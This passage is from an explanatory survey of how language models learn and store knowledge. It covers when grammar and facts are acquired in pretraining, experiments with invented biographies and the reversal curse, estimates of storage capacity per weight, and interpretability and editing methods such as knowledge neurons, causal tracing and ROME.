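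Scores on the one common-sense task among the classifier tests, working out what a pronoun refers to, improved significantly only between 1 and 30 billion words of pretraining text. Scores on most of the harder language-understanding tasks, for which the models had extra training, also improved fastest after 1 billion words.

The pronoun result is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single noisy task and the 30-billion-word model was trained on a different mix of text. Its training text included news and web pages, while the other models had only Wikipedia and self-published books. Given the RoBERTa results on mixed text, some of the late rise could come from this variety rather than the amount of text.

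More text can also change how a model uses grammar it has already encoded. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that RoBERTa learned to represent linguistic features from relatively little text, but began to rely on them rather than on surface cues, when either would work, only after somewhere between 1 and 30 billion words.

### Open models with public checkpoints

Researchers can now run these studies without pretraining a model themselves, because the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI have published checkpoints from throughout the training of their OLMo and Pythia models. These models predict the next word, and the largest have about a hundred times as many weights as RoBERTa-base.

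Models still learn grammar early in pretraining. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) tested ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, jumped at around 10 billion tokens, about when the model started to write well-formed sentences. Scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, school science questions and mathematical word problems rose later and were still improving long after the jump. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in models of eight sizes.

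*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand the meaning of a grammatical construction, separately from its form. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, and the test checks whether a model assigns that conclusion a higher probability than the reverse. On BLiMP, which tests grammatical form, OLMo-2 scored about 80% by 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two after that. On CxMP, it improved slowly from about 10 billion tokens until the end of training. For part of that time it relied on shortcuts, such as always preferring the same name in both versions of a question. A high BLiMP score therefore shows much less than full knowledge of English grammar, if grammar includes what constructions mean.

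The main revision concerns when models learn facts. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, a different team, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Its English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly changed up to 1.7 trillion. By that account, OLMo learned its facts in the first eighth of the period studied, while RoBERTa needed more than half of its run.

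The two results are easier to reconcile in tokens than in percentages. RoBERTa's whole run came to about 128 billion tokens, counting repeats, so it ended before the point where OLMo's factual score levelled off:

| Model | Test | Tokens read when the score levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Classifiers for language | About 25 billion |
| RoBERTa-base | BLiMP | About 46 billion |
| OLMo-2 7B and 13B | BLiMP | About 50 billion |
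| RoBERTa-base | Most tests of facts and common sense | Over 64 billion |
| OLMo-7B | 1,197 facts in English | About 209 billion |
| OLMo-2 7B and 13B | Meaning of constructions | Still rising after several trillion |

The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but in both cases grammar scores levelled off well before scores on factual knowledge. Learning facts looks slower in a short training run than in a long one.

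The plateau at 80% may also apply only to well-known facts. The 1,197 facts are probably well known, since the test set has them in 12 languages. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that its models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, and that the last 20,000 updates had the highest share of newly learned facts. The models learned 8% of facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of facts that appeared over a thousand times. This fits the swings Chiang and colleagues saw in ALBERT, and it means the average can stay steady while a model learns and forgets many individual facts.

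### Frequency

The simplest explanation for the order is that some kinds of knowledge appear more often in the training text. If sentences average 20 words, 10 million words contain half a million sentences, and most of them have a subject and a verb that must agree. What the model learns about agreement from one sentence also applies to others. A fact about Dante may appear in only a few of those sentences, and learning it doesn't help the model learn a fact about Oasis. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for differences within grammar. Agreement is frequent and usually involves nearby words, while question-word constructions are rarer and span longer distances.

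Liu and colleagues counted the documents in OLMo's training text that mention both the subject and the object of each fact. Across languages, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance that the model answered correctly. They also used the count alone to predict whether OLMo would recall a fact, and in English they were right for 82% of facts. Predicting that OLMo recalls every fact would have been right for about 80%, so the correlation is better evidence that recall is related to the count.

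Repetition also matters because models gradually lose facts they have learned. Chang, Park and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024) inserted invented facts into OLMo's training text. Each exposure raised the probability OLMo assigned to the fact, but the gain then shrank.

A model can also learn a language's grammar later when its training data contains less of that language. OLMo-2 was trained mostly on English, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that it learned grammar later and more slowly in French and Chinese than in English.

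### Unequal tests

The tests for different kinds of knowledge differ in difficulty, which could by itself produce some of the order. BLiMP offers two choices, while LAMA offers thousands. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that when the answer to a factual question was a person's name, OLMo-7B had the right name among its top ten candidates fairly early in training but took longer to rank it first, so the same knowledge would have appeared earlier under a more lenient test.

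Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of difficulty among questions from the same benchmark. They took eight models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year, and sorted 16,239 questions by how much the probability of the question and its right answer varied across the models. They then followed six other models through pretraining. Scores on the most and least variable questions started out roughly level, but scores on the most variable finished 7.3 points higher, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Adjusting for the questions' average probability, a rough measure of difficulty, reduced the gap to 3.7 points. The adjusted gap was only 0.5 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, but 6.9 on science and exam questions. If difficulty accounts for this much within a benchmark, it could account for a good deal of the gap between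 a grammar test and a test of facts.

Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Oba and Sugawara scored both of their tests by comparing probabilities and still found that form came before meaning. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier wrote two-choice tests for arithmetic ("36 × 41 = 1476" or "1486") and for matching brackets, and neither followed the same course as grammar. Brackets came earlier, so test format alone doesn't determine the timing. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that grammar levelled off before a set of tests that included physical common sense, even after controlling for difficulty and length. However, it compared Pythia models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model.

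The order also depends on when a task is counted as learned. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families 91 small tasks with exact answers, such as turning "run" into "running" or "Afghanistan" into "Kabul". They first counted a task as learned when accuracy passed 80%. By that standard, the models learned the tasks in a similar order: copying, then switching between capital and small letters, then word forms such as plurals, and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 would be an identical order.

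The correlation fell to about 0.5 when a task counted as learned once the model reached a set share of its own best score. A weak model that never gets more than 10% of capitals right reaches 80% of its best score when it gets 8% right. This may happen early, but it is little evidence that the model has learned capitals. The 2021 RoBERTa study used this relative standard, so its figures of 20% and "more than half" probably wouldn't apply to other models. The fixed standard gives a more stable order, but only two of the 91 tasks, capitals and currencies, tested facts about the world.

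## Training on invented facts: what makes a fact usable, and how much fits

A model that can answer "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" may have learned the fact from a biography, or its training data may have included that question with its answer. Nobody can rule out the second possibility for a model trained on trillions of words, since the question could have appeared in French or in broken English. Researchers therefore invent people and facts about them. A model can only have learned an invented person's birthplace from sentences the researchers wrote, and they know how many there were and how each was worded.

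Inventing facts also removes much of the guessing that inflated LAMA scores. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that researchers can make each fact independent of the others, so that a model can't infer one from another.

### A hundred thousand biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people. A program gave each one a unique name and picked a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is the location of the employer's headquarters. Each attribute became one sentence, based on one of about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger "was born on October 2, 1996" and "had a professional role at Meta Platforms".

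They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights from scratch on only these biographies. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whom it had seen only in the biographies.

With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. When it reread a biography, it predicted the start of each attribute correctly over 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million weights that had gone through the biographies 1,350 times failed too. What helped was variety in the text:

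| What the model read about each person | Test questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41 |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies with different wording and order | 96.6 |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the model's activations at six points in each biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the employer was only 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the text before it, including the birth date and the university. A question supplies only the person's name, so it doesn't trigger the same prediction. The model did fairly well only on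 questions about the birth date, which always came right after the name in the biographies, and it answered 33% of those correctly.

When the model had trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifiers could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. When the order of the attributes keeps changing, the name is the only thing that reliably comes before every attribute, so the model links each attribute to the name.

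In Calderon and colleagues' sense, the model has encoded the facts from the single biographies, but no amount of later training on questions enabled it to recall them. The ability to recall some encoded facts (the "lost keys") may therefore have to develop during pretraining.

Mixing the questions into pretraining raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The model learned the answers from the questions first and only later connected them to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test.

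Varying the biographies of some people also improves a model's answers about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and trained the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their biographies had not changed. Adding general text instead improved the model's English but not its answers.

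A model trained to fill in masked words, as BERT is, mostly failed however varied the text was. It did well only on attributes made of a single word or of independent words, such as a month, day and year. In "Bellevue, WA", the easiest clue to a masked "Bellevue" is "WA", so the model can fill in the city without linking it to the person. LAMA's one-token answers would have hidden most of this weakness.

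### The reversal curse

In all of these biographies the name comes before the attribute. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested questions that run the other way. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training sentences always put the name first for 30 of the celebrities and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

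They trained the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights, on these sentences and then asked questions in both directions. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is partly due to the marking, since a description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reversed test, when the model read the description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set.

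Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, other training settings, a larger dataset and extra celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but none of these helped models recall facts in reverse. Paraphrases didn't help either, though varied text had helped models answer questions about Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The varied text seems to need to include facts in the order the question uses. Models could easily reverse a statement in their prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores, not in their logic.

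*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation of the reversal curse. Training a next-word predictor on "A is B" teaches it to predict B after A. Answering the reverse question requires predicting A after B, which that sentence doesn't train it to do.

To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it got 79% right. When they asked it to name the children of the parents it had named, it got 33% right. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment on invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and its developers may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such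 training showed the same gap.

The main experiment adds facts to an already pretrained model, which might not work the same way as pretraining. But Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on invented facts.

Later work has mostly looked for ways to prevent the curse:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversed test where Llama got 0%. A modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.
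- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. With the same total computation as ordinary training, this did far better on reversed questions.
- *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a certain kind of example to the training data is enough, even for a transformer with one layer.

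These methods may work by storing the fact a second time. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods on four reversal tests and found that a model could answer reversed questions only if its training had made it predict A as well as B. The activations suggested that the model stored the two directions as separate entries, with little sign of a single fact usable in both. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures occur even in models that read in both directions.

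### Adding facts during pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on little besides biographies, repeating each one many times. In real pretraining, a fact turns up now and then among billions of unrelated sentences. Chang and colleagues imitated this by inserting invented facts into OLMo's training text. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia, including one about the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints. They showed the model 40 of the passages ten times in identical words, 40 ten times with new wording each time, and 40 only once. The repeats were 100 updates apart.

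After every update, they measured the probability that the model gave to the last few words of three kinds of sentence:

- a sentence copied from the passage
- a paraphrase of that sentence
- a new sentence meant to require combining several parts of the passage ("composition")

Each exposure raised the model's probability most for sentences copied from the passages and least for sentences that required combining facts. When the passages were reworded each time, the gap between copied and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared. Identical repeats gave larger gains at first, but the model lost them faster, and the two methods did about equally well by the end of the experiment.

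The loss follows a simple rule. If $R$ is the share of the total gain that remains after $t$ further updates, then between updates $t_1$ and $t_2$ it changes by about

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

A value of 0.25 for $a$ means that a quarter of the gain disappears between the 10th and the 100th update, and another quarter between the 100th and the 1,000th. The values of $a$ for OLMo-7B, resumed after 500 billion tokens, were:

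| How the passage was repeated | Copied sentence | Paraphrase | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| In identical words | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| In new wording each time | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Composition improved least but also faded most slowly. The slower fading is less certain, because at a later checkpoint new wording no longer slowed the forgetting of composition. The composition sentences also don't test only the combining of facts. One of them says that the Martian government sped up the country's democratic transition, which restates a single sentence of the passage in the opposite order. Some of the slow progress may therefore be due to the reversal curse.

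Chang and colleagues extended these lines to estimate when a gain would vanish completely. For sentences copied from passages that were repeated word for word, the estimate was roughly 100 billion tokens. A fact that recurs less often than some interval like this would never become probable enough to appear in the model's answers, however long training went on. This could explain why rare facts are hard to learn, but the experiment followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the estimate is a long extrapolation. They also measured probabilities and did not check whether the model could produce the facts.

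Later checkpoints learned new facts no faster than earlier ones, but the model with 7 billion weights learned more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that longer pretraining helps mainly by exposing the model to more facts more often.

### How many facts fit

A larger model can store more facts, and invented facts make it possible to estimate how many. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts in bits. A fact with two equally likely values takes one bit to record, and a fact with $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits. For one invented person:

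| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

A model may know some of this only roughly, so they subtract what it gets wrong. Leaving out a smaller term for the names, the number of bits stored per weight is

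$$R=\frac{N\,\log_2\!\left(S_0/e^{p}\right)}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of weights, and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes, so $\log_2 S_0$ is 47.59. The loss $p$ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a person's true attributes, averaged over people, and is zero for perfect knowledge. If the model gives a person's true combination a probability of 1/8, the formula counts 44.59 bits for that person instead of 47.59.

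They trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on facts about up to 10 million people, showing each fact 1,000 times. At every size, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and no model stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best models stored only about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits each to 8 made almost no difference, while rounding them to 4 cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. Models with no feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, which is evidence against the view that only those layers can store facts.

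At 2 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights holds 2 billion bits. If a typical fact takes 10 bits, which is one choice among 1,024 equally likely values, the model can hold 200 million facts. At the 1 bit per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures, it can hold 100 million.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this figure with a higher one, about 3.6 bits per weight, from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues. That study estimated the total that a model can memorise about its particular training data, separate from what it learns about data in general. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the values of the facts, and exclude any capacity their models used to learn the sentences around those values. The 2-bit figure is more relevant to training memory because it refers to facts that the models could be trained to give in answer to questions.

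Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The estimate depends on their belief that the 20.5 billion words in these sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word, but nobody has measured this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion weights.

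Irrelevant training text also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much "junk" text and showed each useful fact 100 times, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage cut the twentyfold reduction to twofold. The domain name of a reliable website could serve the same purpose in real training text, since a model can learn by itself which sources are rich in facts.

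### Keeping rare facts in separate weights

Rare facts fade partly because text on every other subject keeps changing the same weights. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple tried giving each subject its own weights. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, then kept splitting each group into 16 until there were four levels. In their main design, every group on the first three levels has its own block of weights. For each document or question, the system finds the matching group at each of these levels and adds its block to a small main model. Training changes only the blocks in use, so a text about football doesn't change the chemistry block.

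The table shows average accuracy on seven tests classed as needing specific knowledge. The blocks in use add about 10% to the size of the main model. The middle column uses a block of the same size that doesn't depend on the topic, to control for the extra weights and training.

| Weights in the main model | No extra weights (%) | Same block for every topic (%) | Blocks chosen by topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
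| 160 million | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

The seven tests include HellaSwag and PIQA, on which models can do well without seeing the question, so this average is not a clean measure of factual knowledge. A test of the atomic numbers of the chemical elements is more direct. On the fifth of elements that the training text mentions least, the 1.4-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 17% to 83%. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank in the 410-million-weight model, accuracy over all the elements fell from 70% to 20%, so the facts seem to be stored in the blocks that match their topic.

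The method reduces the number of weights in use at any moment, but not the total. The bank for the smallest model has 4.6 billion weights, nearly 30 times as many as the model itself. A phone could keep the bank in slow storage and load only the weights it needs.

It also combines remembering with looking up. The bank consists of weights learned in pretraining, which makes it training memory, but the system fetches those weights by topic, much as a search engine fetches documents. For the 410-million-parameter model, the bank did better than searching Wikipedia (44.5% against 41.6%), and using both did best (45.7%).

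Cheng and colleagues introduced Engram in 2026. *Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "conditional memory" that a model accesses through sparse lookup, using only a few of the stored entries at a time.

### Learning rules from examples

In their own experiments, Long and colleagues use invented worlds to study rules instead of facts. In one task, a gripper moves blocks, and the model has to learn when a move is allowed and what the result is. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model, on records of moves, then tested it on new situations without the records.

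Variety helped here as well. With the number of training steps fixed, drawing the records from 1,600 starting examples instead of 50 raised accuracy at identifying allowed moves from 39.0% to 61.8%. A model trained only on sequences of 16 moves predicted the final state correctly 64.4% of the time across several lengths, while one trained on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16 moves got 99.0% with 30% less text. The long sequences contain the same rules, but the model trained only on them did badly on short ones.

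Adding more types of action instead lowered accuracy. On the same questions about five actions, it fell from 98.7% when the model had learned only those five to 47.7% when it had learned 20. Long and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to learn alongside many others. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so the model probably also got less practice with each rule, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

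### From invented people to real ones

Most of these experiments use models that are tiny by current standards, but size alone doesn't seem to remove the failures. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with 1 billion weights and 20 million people, and cite another team that confirmed the main findings on Llama-7B, which had ordinary pretraining. The reversal curse appeared in GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

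The training text is a bigger difference. Web pages describe well-known people in many wordings and orders, and the celebrity experiment suggests that this variety also helps a model use facts about people who appear in only one text. The 9.7% is therefore good evidence that a model can memorise a fact without being able to use it, but weak evidence of how often this happens in real models. The same applies to reversed questions. Text about real people often states a fact both ways, which may be why GPT-4 got a third of the reversed questions about real people right, while GPT-3 got almost none right about invented celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction. Other researchers have since asked models from 2025 and 2026 reversed questions,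 and have used invented facts to test whether a model can combine two of them.

The capacity figures are the hardest to apply to real facts. Few real facts appear 1,000 times in text free of junk, so 2 bits per weight is optimistic for most of what a model reads. But real facts can often be partly predicted from one another. Someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, so a model that has stored the birthplace needs fewer bits to store the language. The estimate of 200 million facts per billion weights is a guide to scale, and the true number depends on how predictable the facts are.

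## Changing the weights: where knowledge is stored

To learn whether a model's answer depends on a fact that a classifier can detect in its activations, researchers have to interfere with the model. They did this when they switched off the units that respond to agreement. They can set a part's output to zero, disrupt the model and then restore one part, or rewrite some of the weights.

Researchers studying where facts are stored have mostly changed the weights in the feed-forward part of each layer. These parts hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and they look like a memory on a simple reading of their arithmetic.

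### A layer as a lookup table

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward layer computes a weighted sum. Leaving out constant terms, it turns the vector $\mathbf{x}$ for a word into

$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Each key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and value $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a list of weights. The product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i$ is large when $\mathbf{x}$ resembles the key, and $f$ typically replaces negative products with zero. Each key-value pair, which Geva and colleagues call a memory, therefore adds its value to the output in proportion to how well its key matches $\mathbf{x}$.

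Suppose the vector at the end of "The capital of France is" has only three numbers, which stand for "about France", "about Japan" and "asks for a capital". Then $\mathbf{x} = (1, 0, 1)$. Suppose also that each value lists the points it adds to the scores of "Paris", "Tokyo" and "French":

| Memory | Key | $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}$ | After $f$ | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
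| Capital of Japan | (−2, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Anything French | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Total | | | | | (5, 0, 1) |

Softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 98% for "Paris". Without the first memory, the scores would be (1, 0, 1), and "Paris" would fall to 42%, level with "French". In a real model, each value is a vector of the same length as the activations. Each layer adds its output to the vector from the layer below, and the model converts the result into word scores only after the top layer.

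Geva and colleagues examined 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories in each layer to see what real keys match. For each key, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that matched it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these beginnings and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as text ending with "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television shows.

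The values fit the account less well. Geva and colleagues converted each value into word probabilities and checked whether its top word was the one that followed the key's best-matching text. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, and the rate rose to 3.5% in later layers. That is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%), but the top word still seldom matched the next word. A typical text also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every memory in it. The arithmetic does work like a lookup, but the result usually combines hundreds of entries. A pattern such as "ends with a time range" is also not a fact about the world.

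As recently as 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* described a feed-forward layer, on one interpretation, as a module for retrieving knowledge.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the memories behind particular facts in BERT-base. They call the number $f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$ a neuron, so a neuron's value is how strongly one memory responds. BERT-base has 36,864 of them for each word it reads. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave each neuron at the blank a score:

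$$\mathrm{Attr}(w)=\bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal value, and $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a given value. The integral adds up the effect of raising the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value. If only that neuron changes, the result equals $P(\bar{w})-P(0)$, which is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues repeated this for about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them, to exclude neurons that respond only to one particular wording.

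They found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That average is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because they had adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons had almost no effect. Some of the 29% drop is expected, because the method selects neurons whose removal should hurt the answer. In a more independent test, on sentences from the web, the neurons for Dublin responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less to "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland", although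 both sentences name the city and the country.

A 29% drop also leaves most of the probability intact, so something else in BERT must support the answer besides these few neurons.

### Damaging the input and restoring one part

Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where the answer comes out. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every word and layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, with a method they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

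1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. The model reads the same text, but with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". It can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. The noise stays, but the researchers put one saved activation back and let the model compute the rest.

If the third run makes "Seattle" likely again, the restored activation must carry information on which the answer depends. The size of the effect is

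$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{answer})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention output recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

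Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that locating methods such as tracing tend to identify where a model processes the entity, not the full fact about it. Tracing is likely to have this limitation because its noise hides the subject but not the relation.

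### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues then tested their proposal by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the value weights of one feed-forward layer as a matrix $W$ that turns a list of neuron values $k$ into an output $v$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first collect the list $k_*$ that the layer produces at the end of the name "Space Needle", averaged over short random texts before it. Next they search for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" but leave its continuation of "The Space Needle is a" much as it was. Then they change the weights once:

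$$\hat{W}=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the lists usually vary, and the edit uses it to disturb other facts as little as possible.

An invented example with lists of two numbers, leaving out $C$, shows why disturbance is a risk. The outputs are points for "Seattle", "London" and "Paris":

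| Landmark | $k$ | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Big Ben | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Another Seattle landmark | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

Big Ben stays in London, but the other Seattle landmark has moved to Paris too, because its list resembles that of the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues therefore built a test set, CounterFact, that checks paraphrases of the edited statement as well as similar subjects that should not change. In the first two columns below, a case counts as a success if the model gives the new, false answer more probability than the true one. In the last column, the true answer has to stay ahead. The figures are percentages for GPT-2 XL:

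| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Extra training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Extra training with a limit on the changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the changes) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME made edits that held for paraphrases without also affecting similar subjects. It worked best when applied at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to the location found by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

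The edits had odd side effects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so altering both takes two edits. This agrees with the reversal curse and with the evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately.

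### Recall in steps

Tracing shows where a model holds information about the subject, but not how the answer gets from there to the end of the sentence. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They used about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

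Since only attention passes information between words, they blocked the last word from attending to certain earlier words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The model thus seems to pass the relation ("is owned by") to the last word first and use the subject afterwards.

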